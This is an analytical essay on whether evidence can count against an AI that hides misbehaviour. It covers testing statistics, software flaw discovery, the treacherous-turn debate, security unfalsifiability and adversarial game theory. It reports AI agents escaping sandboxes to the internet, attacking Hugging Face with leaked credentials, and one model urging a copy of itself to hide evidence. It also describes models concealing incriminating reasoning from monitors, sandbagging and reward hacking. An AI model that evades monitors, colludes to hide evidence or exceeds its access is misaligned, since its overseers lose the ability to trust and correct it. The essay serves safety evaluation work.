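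OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Monitors may therefore flag Astra less often partly because they miss more, which makes it harder to know what a clean record would show about a system that hides its behavior.

### From tests to ordinary use

Almost all these figures come from conditions that encourage misbehaviour. The testers had turned off safeguards, some of the tasks were impossible, and in AISI's runs the agents could reach the open internet. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses with customers would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. The company with the software agent should expect far fewer attempts than AISI saw with Mythos 5 if it gives the agent solvable tasks and only the access it needs.

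Models also misbehave outside formal tests. OpenAI told METR about incidents it had found by monitoring how its own staff use its models. In one kind of incident, METR reports, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed these incidents and disclosed them.

Even the testers sometimes notice these problems late. AISI had no monitoring for watching its agents as they worked, and learned of the problem when a general security system flagged unusual data leaving its network. At OpenAI, staff traced an alert on 27 June to agents misusing the shared software service, and decided they didn't need to stop the test. An ordinary business that checks only whether the finished software works would probably miss more than AISI or OpenAI did.

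Ordinary use also involves many more tasks than any test. Suppose a model uses a harmful loophole in one task out of 100,000. A tester who runs 122 tasks will almost certainly see nothing, but customers who run ten million tasks should expect about 100 cases. Nobody has published a reliable rate for ordinary use, and one can't be inferred from the test results because the test conditions are too different.

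### Do loopholes run out?

People can repair a loophole once they know about it. If a system has a limited number of loopholes, each repair leaves fewer for the next opponent, and the system could eventually become safe even from an opponent that finds every loophole. Security researchers have argued for over twenty years about whether this happens with software flaws.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla examined records of flaws reported in several widely used programs. If the supply of flaws were running out, people should have found fewer as each program aged. Rescorla could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. He found little evidence that finding and fixing flaws made software much better.

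Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied one operating system, OpenBSD, over seven and a half years and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it, which let them separate old flaws from those that came in with new code. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported the old flaws less often over time. But the process was slow. Half the old flaws that people found had survived at least 2.6 years after the study began, and that figure excludes flaws nobody had found by the end.

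These studies conflict less than they appear to. Rescorla found no decline in his data, but that doesn't show there was none. Ozment and Schechter had more detailed data, but only for one system, whose developers were known for searching their code for security flaws. Together, the studies suggest that flaws can become scarcer in code that people stop changing and keep checking. Most companies keep adding features, which can introduce new flaws.

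Both studies also measured what people could find with the methods of their time. A better method can turn up flaws that everyone had missed, as seems to have happened with Mozilla's Firefox browser. In 2026 Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had helped it find 22 security flaws, which it fixed in Firefox 148. It then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and fixed another 271 in Firefox 150. People had been searching Firefox for decades, so if they had already found nearly all its flaws, a better searcher should have found very few.

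The search showed that Firefox had many more flaws than people had found, and Firefox now has at least 271 fewer. Mozilla optimistically concluded that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders may now be able to find them all, but the large number found doesn't establish this. To learn how many are left, Mozilla would need to know how many another search of the same quality would find.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one search of a program finds *a* flaws, an independent search finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the total is roughly

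*N* ≈ *ab*/*c*.

Suppose the searches find 100 and 80 flaws. If 40 flaws appear in both, the estimated total is about 200, and about 60 remain after the company fixes everything that either search found. If only 4 appear in both, the estimated total is about 2,000, and more than 1,800 remain. The estimate is too low when both searches find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Two models from one developer might well do that, so a company should use searchers that are as different as possible.

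In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking ability, set Astra and Sol to attack real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws that Sol had missed, some in widely used software. This is a small piece of evidence that a program that has withstood Sol's attacks may still have flaws Astra can find. Astra is also far from finding every flaw, since it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest.

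Fixing only part of a system may achieve little when many agents keep searching for flaws, as OpenAI learned. On 26 June, some of its agents exploited an unknown flaw in the shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, told the manufacturer about the flaw, blocked the vulnerable parts and resumed its tests on 7 July. By the end of 9 July, an agent had reached the internet through a different unknown flaw in the same service. OpenAI describes two more flaws that agents had exploited by 13 July.

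Finding four flaws in less than three weeks doesn't prove that there will always be more. OpenAI eventually solved the problem by removing the service from the agents' environment, so they could no longer exploit its remaining flaws. This is often better than trying to find every flaw. If the company's agent doesn't need to install software while it works, its engineers can take away that ability without knowing how many flaws the installer has.

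Finding every software flaw would not have been enough to stop OpenAI's agents. On 19 July, they gained further access through a flaw that was already public but that OpenAI had not yet fixed on the machine they were using. The login details that helped them get into Hugging Face had been left by people where anyone could find them, and checking code will not stop people from doing that again.

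## Can any evidence count against an opponent that would hide it?

Suppose the company's agent works for a year, passes every test and never touches a customer record. A safe agent could have this history, but so could one that wants the records, knows the engineers would switch it off if they found out, and is waiting until it can take the records without getting caught. The engineers need to know how much evidence a year of good behaviour provides that the agent is safe.

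### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. He was answering people who proposed to keep a new AI in a closed environment, test it many times and release it only if it always behaved well. The legal scholar John Danaher sets out Bostrom's reply in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). An AI with unfriendly aims may realise that it will achieve more if people release it, so it behaves well in the tests and shows its real aims only when it is "strong enough that human opposition is ineffectual".

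Bostrom thought such a system might also hide its abilities by under-reporting its progress and deliberately failing some of the harder tests. Its programmers could secretly watch its internal workings, but a clever enough system might expect this and adjust its thinking. It might even accept being shut down if it predicted that the programmers would then build another AI with similar aims. They would have the best chance of catching it in the short time after it first thought of deceiving people and before it began to conceal that thought.

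The argument holds only if the system has an aim that it expects people to oppose and can tell that the time to pursue that aim hasn't come. If either condition is missing, good behaviour is ordinary evidence of safety, as it is for a lift.

### God, the deer and the self-driving car

Danaher noticed that Bostrom's reply resembles one that some religious philosophers give to the problem of evil. Critics of religion argue that suffering that seems pointless probably is, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would have prevented it. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. These philosophers, known as sceptical theists, answer that people know only some of the goods and evils there are and have no good reason to think these are typical of the rest, so the deer's suffering might serve a purpose that no human could understand.

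In both debates, someone believes in a being far more intelligent and powerful than people. A critic argues from how things seem to how they are, and the believer replies that human minds are too limited to draw that conclusion. Danaher grants three differences. First, God is supposed to have the greatest possible intelligence and power, while a superintelligence would only have a great deal of both. Second, God is supposed to have created everything, so everything we see is some evidence of his character, but not everything we see is evidence of an AI's character. Third, sceptical theists refuse to infer real evil from apparent evil, whereas Bostrom refuses to infer real goodness from apparent goodness.

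Critics think sceptical theism has an unacceptable consequence. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. He should obviously call an ambulance, but for all he knows the child's suffering serves some greater good. If his answer about the deer leaves him unable to decide about the child, he has a reason to give up that answer. Danaher asks whether the treacherous turn has a similar problem, and leaves open whether sceptical theists can escape theirs.

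Danaher thinks that assuming an opponent would hide the evidence may leave people with no evidence they can trust, at least when they deal with AI. If a dangerous system would pretend to be stupid, then a system that seems stupid might be dangerous. He wrote that, for all anyone could tell, Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, might already have been waiting for its chance.

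Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this. One is that the treacherous turn commits people to absurd beliefs, so they should abandon or revise the idea. Engineers routinely and successfully infer from tests how a machine will behave later. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, and everyone sensibly ignores this when making plans. On this view, AI may still be dangerous, but people should trust careful testing more and give less weight to stories that are merely possible.

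The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right but should be more alarmed. If nobody can tell what such a mind is planning, people should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the turn. The benefits of AI would not justify continuing, because a system might provide them as part of a plan that ends badly. Danaher adds that this conclusion is harder to dismiss because a few observations of an AI in a closed environment are weaker evidence about the AI than a whole universe would be about God. He doesn't choose between the two conclusions, but asks people on both sides to settle how likely a scenario must be before it deserves attention.

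The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the first conclusion. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction and gives no particular reason to expect the sun won't rise. Bostrom's argument gives a specific reason to expect a change, and it applies only to systems that can plan and conceal. IBM built Watson to search text and rank possible answers, and such a program has no obvious way to form a secret plan. So a person can take the treacherous turn seriously without suspecting every machine, if they can say roughly how capable a system must be to carry it out. Danaher's dilemma is much harder for someone who assumes perfect concealment from the start.

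### What a hundred clean tests are worth

Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that their agent is hostile, meaning that it would take the records if it could do so safely. They run *n* tests, each offering what looks like a chance to take them. A harmless agent always passes. A hostile agent gives itself away in each test with probability *s*, independently of the others. After *n* clean tests, Bayes' theorem gives

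P(hostile | *n* clean tests) = 0.1 × (1 − *s*)^*n* / (0.1 × (1 − *s*)^*n* + 0.9).

If a hostile agent never slips, *s* is zero and the probability that the agent is hostile stays at 10% however many tests the engineers run. If a hostile agent slips in 2% of tests, it has about a 13% chance of getting through 100 tests without slipping, so 100 tests with no slip lower the probability that the agent is hostile to about 1.5%.

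| How often a hostile agent slips | After 100 clean tests | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 test in 10,000 | 9.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 test in 1,000 | 9.1% | 3.9% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 test in 50 | 1.5% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

Evidence still counts against an opponent that hides extremely well, though the engineers need a lot of it. Evidence becomes useless only when they assume the opponent hides perfectly.

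The engineers may not know how well a hostile agent would hide. Suppose they divide their 10% into 9% for an agent that slips in one test in 50 and 1% for one that never slips. The total probability of hostility falls to 2.4% after 100 clean tests and 1.1% after 1,000, and more tests of this kind can't reduce it further. They would need other evidence about the agent that never slips, such as evidence on whether an agent with these abilities could conceal anything for that long.

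The tests also have to be independent. If every test uses obviously invented customer names, a hostile agent that notices this once will pass them all. A hundred such tests may then provide no more evidence than one, which would leave the probability at 9.8%.

To measure how often a hostile agent would get caught, the engineers can order a copy of the agent to steal the records undetected, run it through the tests and count how often they catch it. The measurement applies only to that copy. Next year's agent may hide better, and an agent with its own reasons for stealing may be more careful than one following orders.

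A system waiting to seize power has a further advantage, because it can pass tests without recognising them, as long as it notices that it isn't yet strong enough to win. Engineers can test for theft with a convincing fake database, but they would find it much harder to convince a capable system that it could now defeat everyone. A clean test result is therefore better evidence that a system won't steal than that it won't attempt a takeover.

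Bayes' theorem also rules out treating both a failed test and a clean one as signs of danger. Suppose the probability of hostility starts at 10%. With a slip rate of 2%, a single test has a 0.2% chance of exposing the agent, which would raise that probability to 100%. Otherwise it falls to 9.82%. Weighted by how likely they are, these results average exactly 10%, so an engineer who would be more worried after a failed test must be slightly less worried after a clean one.

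### The submarine detector that nobody had found

A group of American experts came close to this mistake in 1976. The United States kept some of its nuclear missiles on submarines, which were safe as long as the Soviet Union couldn't find them. Official estimates since 1971 had said that the Soviet Union would not become able to find them in the open ocean within the years the estimates covered. The director of the CIA agreed to an experiment in which outsiders, known as Team B, reviewed the evidence. Team B's report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says that the organisers deliberately chose people with a more pessimistic view of the Soviet threat.

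Team B pointed out that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on detecting submarines by means other than sound, for example by the wakes they leave. It found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" difficult to understand. It suggested that this could mean the Soviet Union had already put some such systems into service.

Suppose analysts had begun with a 30% chance that a system was in service, split into 15% for a type that American intelligence had an 80% chance of spotting and 15% for a type it could never spot. After a search that finds nothing, the chance of the first type falls to about 3%, while the chance of the second rises to 17%, so Team B's thought wasn't foolish. But the chance that a system of either type is in service falls from 30% to about 20%. Finding nothing can't make it more likely that a system exists, though it does make it more likely that any existing system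 is well hidden.

Team B hedged more than this passage suggests. It said nobody could forecast Soviet success until neutral scientists had reviewed all the evidence. It was certain only that the chance wasn't zero. The large research programme was a legitimate reason for concern. The Senate Intelligence Committee later judged that Team B had made some valid criticisms of the official estimates, especially on technical matters.

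The Soviet Union did have a detector that worked without sound. GeoGarage (2017) describes SOKS, a device on attack submarines that searched for the wakes of other submarines, and quotes a 1974 American intelligence report according to which such methods were unlikely to work at long range. SOKS doesn't show that the Soviet Union could find missile submarines across a whole ocean, which was what mattered. It also doesn't make the failure to find such a system good evidence that one existed, so any case for concern had to rest on the spending and the physics.

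The same is true of the agent. In the example with two kinds of hostile agent, a thousand clean tests raise the probability of a perfect hider from 1% to 1.1%, while the total probability of hostility falls from 10% to the same 1.1%. A colleague who says the clean record only shows how well the agent hides is right that a perfect hider has become slightly more likely, but overlooks that the agent is now much less likely to be hostile at all.

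### Homemade cookies and a Ponzi scheme

The best-known recent accusation of this kind is against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, because training would give it aims that its developers neither chose nor could predict, and it would win any conflict with people. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the book relies on parables and offers almost no evidence. All three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin by saying that critics accuse them of endangering the world through their work.

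Critics don't expect evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, but they think a theory about what training does to AI systems should predict something about the systems people have already trained. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training didn't cover, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly.

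Barnett and colleagues object that anyone could be suspected of hiding bad intentions. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies may be generous or may be planning to poison everybody, and the cookies fit both explanations. Nobody should take the poisoning explanation seriously without some specific sign that the coworker wants to kill people.

Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) tells a story with the opposite moral. A spokesman for an investment firm boasts that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144% of it, and he dismisses as mere theory any doubt that the next investors will get the same return. But a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones, would produce the same record until it collapsed. Yudkowsky's point is that there is more than one reason to behave well when the stakes are low.

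The two stories use the same reasoning with different starting probabilities. We know from long experience that coworkers almost never poison each other, so we still assume the cookies are harmless, and we have also learned to be suspicious of a fund that pays a steady 20% a year. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than people, so the starting probability for them has to come from what researchers know about training and existing systems, not from a comparison with coworkers or swindlers.

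Part of the dispute is over how reliably training gives developers what they reward. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected people for surviving and reproducing and produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could only change genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network, giving developers much finer control. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. In a forum discussion of their essay, one commenter replied that developers don't set those connections individually, but choose a score and a simple rule for improving it, both of which would easily fit into DNA. Researchers can investigate this question by comparing what developers reward with what they get, so at least one premise of the forecast is open to evidence.

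Barnett and colleagues also weaken their own charge that the theory is unfalsifiable. The book's online supplement lists misbehaviour by existing systems, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues say these are human kinds of bad behaviour, so they count against the claim that AI systems develop alien aims. But if existing systems can provide evidence against a theory, the theory is falsifiable. A LessWrong user, S.K., disputes their evidence, pointing to a hard-to-explain fixation on spirals that several chatbots share. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, since people have committed genocide.

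Their stronger complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares have treated each new development as compatible with what they already believed. This criticizes how the two defend their theory, and they could answer it by saying in advance what would change their minds.

### Learning from earlier versions

Barnett and colleagues expect people to make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the faults they find. They say OpenAI made its models much more controllable this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without a general solution to alignment.

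Yudkowsky and Soares think this will stop working, because engineers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone, and their methods must then work on the first AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be such a sharp break. They give the example of Microsoft, which governments couldn't easily switch off but which couldn't easily conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in a similar middle range, where people can watch them resist control and correct the problem. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) also finds the break poorly explained. He suspects that they expect a sudden jump in ability, which he considers far from certain.

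Even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first to have a real chance of overpowering people, and no earlier test will have included that chance. This matters more for a system that can judge its own prospects than for a car, because a car in a crash test is nearly identical to the ones on sale and performs the same whether or not it is being tested. S.K. notes that no current model could take over if it tried, so people should expect no attempts whether or not the models are hostile.

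Gradual progress helps most if hostile systems act before they are likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, people have an 82% chance of seeing at least 20 failures before the first success, which is plenty of warning. If a system waits until its chance is 90%, they have only a 10% chance of seeing even one failure first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't wait for a safe moment, and OpenAI learned a great deal from them. This supports the argument Barnett and colleagues made before the attack. But those agents were trying to pass a test they were already taking, so they had little to gain by waiting for years.

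### Which predictions came first?

People who share Yudkowsky's worries sometimes say they predicted the misbehaviour we now see. This would be a good answer to the charge, but only for predictions they published beforehand.

Bostrom's prediction is the clearest case. He wrote that an AI might realise people were testing it, behave well for that reason and deliberately do badly on harder tests. Danaher quoted this in 2015, so nobody can have added it later. By 2026, Christiano had written that current systems often know when someone is testing them, and OpenAI had caught a model trying to hide evidence of its misbehaviour. These incidents give less support to the prediction that an AI would fail on purpose. In the cheating that METR recorded in 2026, models were mostly trying to look more successful than they were.

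The prediction that AI systems would exploit flaws in their scoring deserves less credit, because researchers had already seen it happen. Another commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues cites a 1998 paper about a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The program's designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it kept collecting the reward by riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. In 2004, other researchers described a Lego robot that earned its reward for staying on a track by going back and forth along one straight stretch.

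Yudkowsky and Soares compiled the list in the book's supplement after the events, so it isn't a prediction either. They also appear to have missed at least one development. According to Barnett and colleagues, they foresaw neither today's language models nor how easily developers would make such capable systems behave in a friendly way.

A successful prediction counts for more when the other side thought it less likely. Suppose someone starts with even odds between a pessimistic theory and an optimistic one. If the pessimists gave a 95% chance that systems would exploit their scores and the optimists gave 90%, seeing it happen raises the probability of the pessimistic theory only to 51%. If the pessimists gave an 80% chance that systems would learn to recognise tests and the optimists gave 40%, seeing that happen raises the probability from even odds to 67%. Even this success supports only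 one step in the pessimists' argument, because a system can recognise a test without wanting to kill anyone.

### Forecasts that nobody can safely test

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, passes this test, because people could refute it by building a superintelligence and surviving. But they would have to take the risk to find out, and if the forecast is right, nobody will be left to record the result. Before anyone builds one, people have to judge the forecast by its premises.

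That isn't unscientific. In the story about the investment firm, a scientist admits that the payments would stop after a nuclear war. Nobody has observed this, but he relies on physics that people have tested in other ways. Yudkowsky adds that a claim isn't more likely to be true because it is easier to refute. A single throw can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair, yet most coins are fair.

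This defence works only to the extent that people have tested the premises. Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what people will do before such an AI exists. He reports that Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that forecast depends on three independent premises, each needs a probability of about 99.8%, and nobody has evidence that strong for any of them. This lack of evidence is a much better objection to Yudkowsky's confidence than to his caution, because at 80% each, the chance of catastrophe would still be 51%. As S.K. points out, even a 20% chance of genocide would be a good reason not to build the system.

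The claim that testing and repair will keep working is also a forecast about systems nobody has built, so Barnett and colleagues should also say what evidence would count against it. They could agree to give up the claim if a system passed every test and then broke its rules at its first real opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree to lower their estimate if increasingly capable systems turned down convincing chances to seize power, in tests that had reliably caught systems known to be hostile. Neither result would settle the dispute, but each side would have named evidence that could count against its view.

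An engineer who assumes an unlimited opponent only to state a design requirement or look for hidden premises isn't predicting what the agent will do, so the charge of unfalsifiability doesn't apply to her. It can apply if she claims that the company will lose its records unless it adopts her requirement, because that is a factual claim. The security researcher Cormac Herley has criticised security advice that people defend with claims nobody could disprove.

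The charge also applies if she tells the company's directors that the agent is probably plotting against them. They should ask which test results would lower her estimate, and by how much. If she answers that none would, because the agent would hide everything, the tests can't support her estimate either, and that estimate rests entirely on the probability she started with.

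## What does it cost to plan against the strongest opponent?

Even when an engineer assumes an unlimited opponent only as a design requirement, each safeguard she requires takes up somebody's time or makes the agent less useful. The company would like to keep only the safeguards that are worth the lost time or usefulness, but it is surprisingly hard to find out which those are.

### Why security rules pile up

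Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, traces the difficulty to what people can observe. If "secure" means that nobody will ever break in, then a break-in shows that a system wasn't secure, but a year without one doesn't show that it is, because a break-in may still come. We could observe that a system is secure only if the claim covered a period with an end date.

Suppose an engineer says that a second reviewer for every change is sufficient to protect the customer records. A single theft that gets past two reviewers would prove her wrong. But if she says a second reviewer is necessary, she is claiming that every system without one is insecure. To refute her, a colleague would have to point to a secure system with only one reviewer, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Ten years without a theft wouldn't be enough, because one could happen in the eleventh. Herley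 says he used a password of six lower-case characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but even that doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe.

New evidence can therefore lead engineers to add rules but not to remove them. After an attack, they add whatever rule would have stopped it, but if a decade passes without an attack, they can't tell which of their rules prevented one, or whether any did.

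A mathematical proof doesn't avoid the problem, because it starts from assumptions about the attacker. Herley distinguishes assumptions about what the attacker can't do from assumptions about what the attacker can do. If engineers wrongly assume that nobody can solve a certain equation, a successful attack will eventually reveal the mistake. If they wrongly assume that the attacker can read their password file, they will add protection they didn't need, and nothing they observe will reveal the mistake. Assuming an unlimited opponent is the largest possible assumption of the second kind, so planners who make it can't learn from later events that they overestimated the opponent.

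### A hundred passwords and 1,362 digits of pi

Rules that are each sensible can be impossible to follow together. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a thief who steals one password from using it elsewhere. But a person with 100 accounts, each with a random 40-bit password, would have to remember 4,000 bits. They would also have to remember which password goes with which account, which adds about 525 bits because there are 100!, or about 2^525, ways to match them up. Herley gives the total as 4,525 bits and compares it to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

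The mistake is to treat a sufficient measure as a necessary one. The company could make the same mistake. It might forbid its agent to connect to the internet, to stop one kind of attack, and also require it to download every security update within an hour, to stop another. If the engineers call both rules necessary, they can't run the agent without breaking one, and the reasons they gave for the rules won't help them choose which to break.

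The same difficulty prevents people from ranking security advice. If each piece of advice relies on a different assumption about attackers, people can only compare how plausible the assumptions sound. This makes it hard to say, for example, whether writing passwords down is worse than keeping them for years. Herley cites a survey of 231 computer security experts who disagreed widely about which advice was most important for ordinary users. Many users, faced with a long, unranked list, ignore most of it.

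These points are compatible with looking for a design that would hold against a very strong opponent. Herley doesn't object to claims that something is sufficient, and he notes that finding one way to do a job is often more important than showing it is the only way. The total effort also depends on how often people have to repeat it. If engineers verify a program that didn't strictly need verifying, they waste the effort once. In a comment on a blog post about his paper, Herley contrasted this with a rule that two billion users have to follow.

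### What would show that a safeguard is useless?

Making a more modest claim doesn't fully escape the problem. The engineer could say that a second reviewer improves security, without calling it necessary, and her colleagues could test this by comparing teams with and without one. If the teams with a second reviewer suffer fewer thefts, she is right. But if there is no difference, she still has several good excuses, and Herley lists three.

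Passengers on ships with lifeboats fare no better than those on ships without them until a ship sinks. Attackers may also be using an easier route for now, and would switch to the one the safeguard blocks if the easier route were closed. The attack may also be so rare that comparing users with and without the safeguard can't detect a difference. Suppose it hits one user in a million each year and the safeguard halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow roughly 47 million users with the safeguard and 47 million without it for a year.

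All three excuses are sometimes true, which makes them hard to deal with. But if people can always use them, no result could count against any safeguard. Herley especially criticizes the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". If the safeguard makes no difference, its defender can say that the attackers weren't motivated enough. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, compare this kind of vagueness to the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Scotsmen who leave out the sugar seem to confirm the claim, and its defender can dismiss any who add it as not true Scotsmen. "A sufficiently intelligent AI would get round that" is just as vague unless the speaker says how intelligent is sufficient.

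Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference. The company could write 200 harmful changes, mix them in with the agent's ordinary work and predict that two reviewers will miss at most half as many as one. If one reviewer misses 40 and two miss 38, the second reviewer isn't doing the job under those conditions. A defender could still argue, perhaps rightly, that the result might be different for changes written by a cleverer agent. But then she has to say how those changes would differ, and the company can try to write some.

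In *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Schneier (2016) agrees with most of this but thinks Herley goes too far. He says people can estimate and compare the cost-effectiveness of different measures, even if this is difficult and often "more of an art than a science". One of his readers described a precaution that companies had relaxed. They used to rush out repairs for any flaw that could let a worm, a self-spreading program, move between computers, but they went back to repairing these flaws on their regular schedule when criminals lost interest in worms and turned to making money.

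Herley replied that he wants far more comparisons of cost and outcome, but that they can't help as long as people let an appeal to a sufficiently motivated attacker outweigh a lack of results. The worm example also fits his argument better than it first appears. Companies relaxed because they had changed their minds about what attackers wanted to do, and anyone who assumes an unlimited opponent has ruled out changing their mind in this way.

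### The price of robustness

If a planner can quantify how things go wrong, she can see what she gives up for each extra degree of protection. The operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim named this trade-off the price of robustness in 2004. In their approach, she chooses how many uncertain quantities may take their worst values at the same time. The number can range from none, which gives an ordinary plan, to all of them, which gives a full worst-case plan.

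Suppose the company's reviewers have 1,000 hours each quarter to check the agent's work, which arrives in batches. A batch normally takes 10 hours to check, but a difficult one takes 15. If the company accepts *n* batches and plans for *g* of them to be difficult, it needs

10*n* + 5*g* ≤ 1,000.

Planning for each additional difficult batch reduces the number of batches that can be accepted by half a batch. If each batch independently has a 10% chance of being difficult, we can also calculate how often the reviewers will run out of time.

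| Difficult batches planned for | Batches accepted | Chance of running out of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 95 | 35% |
| 14 | 93 | 4.3% |
| 20 | 90 | 0.02% |
| All of them | 66 | 0% |

The company gets almost complete protection by giving up the first ten batches. Giving up the next 24 removes only a risk of about 1 in 5,600, which is rarely worth losing a quarter of the agent's remaining output.

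But these probabilities assume that batches are difficult by chance. An agent that wanted to exhaust its reviewers could make every batch difficult. Checking 90 batches would then take 1,350 hours, and the company would be safe only if it accepted no more than 66. If it had some reason to believe that the agent could disguise at most 30 difficult batches as ordinary work, it could accept 85. The second number in the inequality now describes what the opponent can do, and the company can calculate how many fewer batches it could accept as that number rises. If it assumed that the opponent could make every batch difficult, rather than just 30, it would have to accept 19 fewer batches a quarter.

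The method can't establish which limit is true. It also needs a list of the things that could go wrong, so, like a proof in cryptography, it covers only loopholes inside the planner's model. But it does show people who disagree about the opponent how much difference their disagreement makes, and they can stop arguing if the difference is one batch a quarter.

### Planning for an attacker who never makes mistakes

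Since August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport has used a program called ARMOR to schedule some of its security staff. An airport with six terminals and four teams of sniffer dogs has to leave some terminals unguarded, and it does best to choose them at random. An attacker who watches for long enough may learn how often the dogs visit each terminal, but not where they will be tomorrow.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) explain it with a small example in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*. In each cell below, the defender's payoff comes first and the attacker's second.

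| | Attacker chooses *c* | Attacker chooses *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Defender chooses *a* | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender chooses *b* | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If they choose at the same time, the defender always does better with *a*. The attacker expects this and chooses *c*, so the defender gets 2. But suppose the defender publicly commits to tossing a coin. The attacker now expects 0.5 from *c* and 1 from *d*, so he chooses *d* and the defender gets 3.5 on average.

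The defender can do slightly better by choosing *a* more often, as long as the attacker still prefers *d*. If she chooses *a* 66% of the time, the attacker expects 0.66 from *c* and 0.68 from *d*. A perfect attacker chooses *d*, and the defender gets 3.66, which is almost the most she can get. But this plan relies on the attacker noticing a difference of 0.02. If he carelessly chooses *c*, she gets only 1.66.

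The software behind ARMOR assumed a perfect attacker. Pita and colleagues compared its plan with five others in four settings based on the airport, with 218 people playing the attacker in a total of 2,960 games. They also varied how much the players could observe of the defender's strategy. Three of the five other plans came from a new method that allowed for human error. It assumed that people may settle for an option close to the best, and that they lean towards treating all possibilities as equally likely. The other two were simple baselines. One chose among the defender's options with equal probability, and the other maximised the defender's worst possible result.

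Against human attackers, the plan that allowed for both human weaknesses did significantly better than the plan that was mathematically best against a perfect attacker. In some cases, even simple baselines such as guarding places at random beat the perfect-attacker plan.

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, continued this work with an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure". Players saw eight gates, three of which had guards, and chose one to open. For each gate they were told the chance of a guard, the reward for finding no guard and the penalty for meeting one. In one game, gate 1 had a guard with probability 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so opening it was worth

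0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 = 1.51

on average. A perfect attacker always opens the gate with the highest average. One of the models Yang and colleagues tested assumes instead that people open better gates more often but sometimes make mistakes, and that they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. If gate *i* is worth *U*ᵢ, the player opens it with probability

*q*ᵢ = e^(λ*U*ᵢ) / Σₖ e^(λ*U*ₖ).

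The number λ measures how precisely the player chooses. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows without limit the player becomes a perfect attacker. Defences based on this model did significantly better against people than the best earlier method, by Pita and colleagues.

Applying the formula to the small example shows why it is risky to assume a perfect attacker. An attacker with λ = 4 picks the better option 88% of the time when his options are worth 0.5 and 1, but only 52% of the time when they are worth 0.66 and 0.68.

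| How often the defender chooses *a* | Result against a perfect attacker | Result against an attacker with λ = 4 | Worst possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.50 | 3.26 | 1.50 |
| 66% | 3.66 | 2.70 | 1.66 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

By choosing *a* 66% of the time instead of half the time, the defender gains 0.16 against a perfect attacker and loses 0.56 against the fallible one. The plan for a perfect attacker does better only when λ is above about 120.

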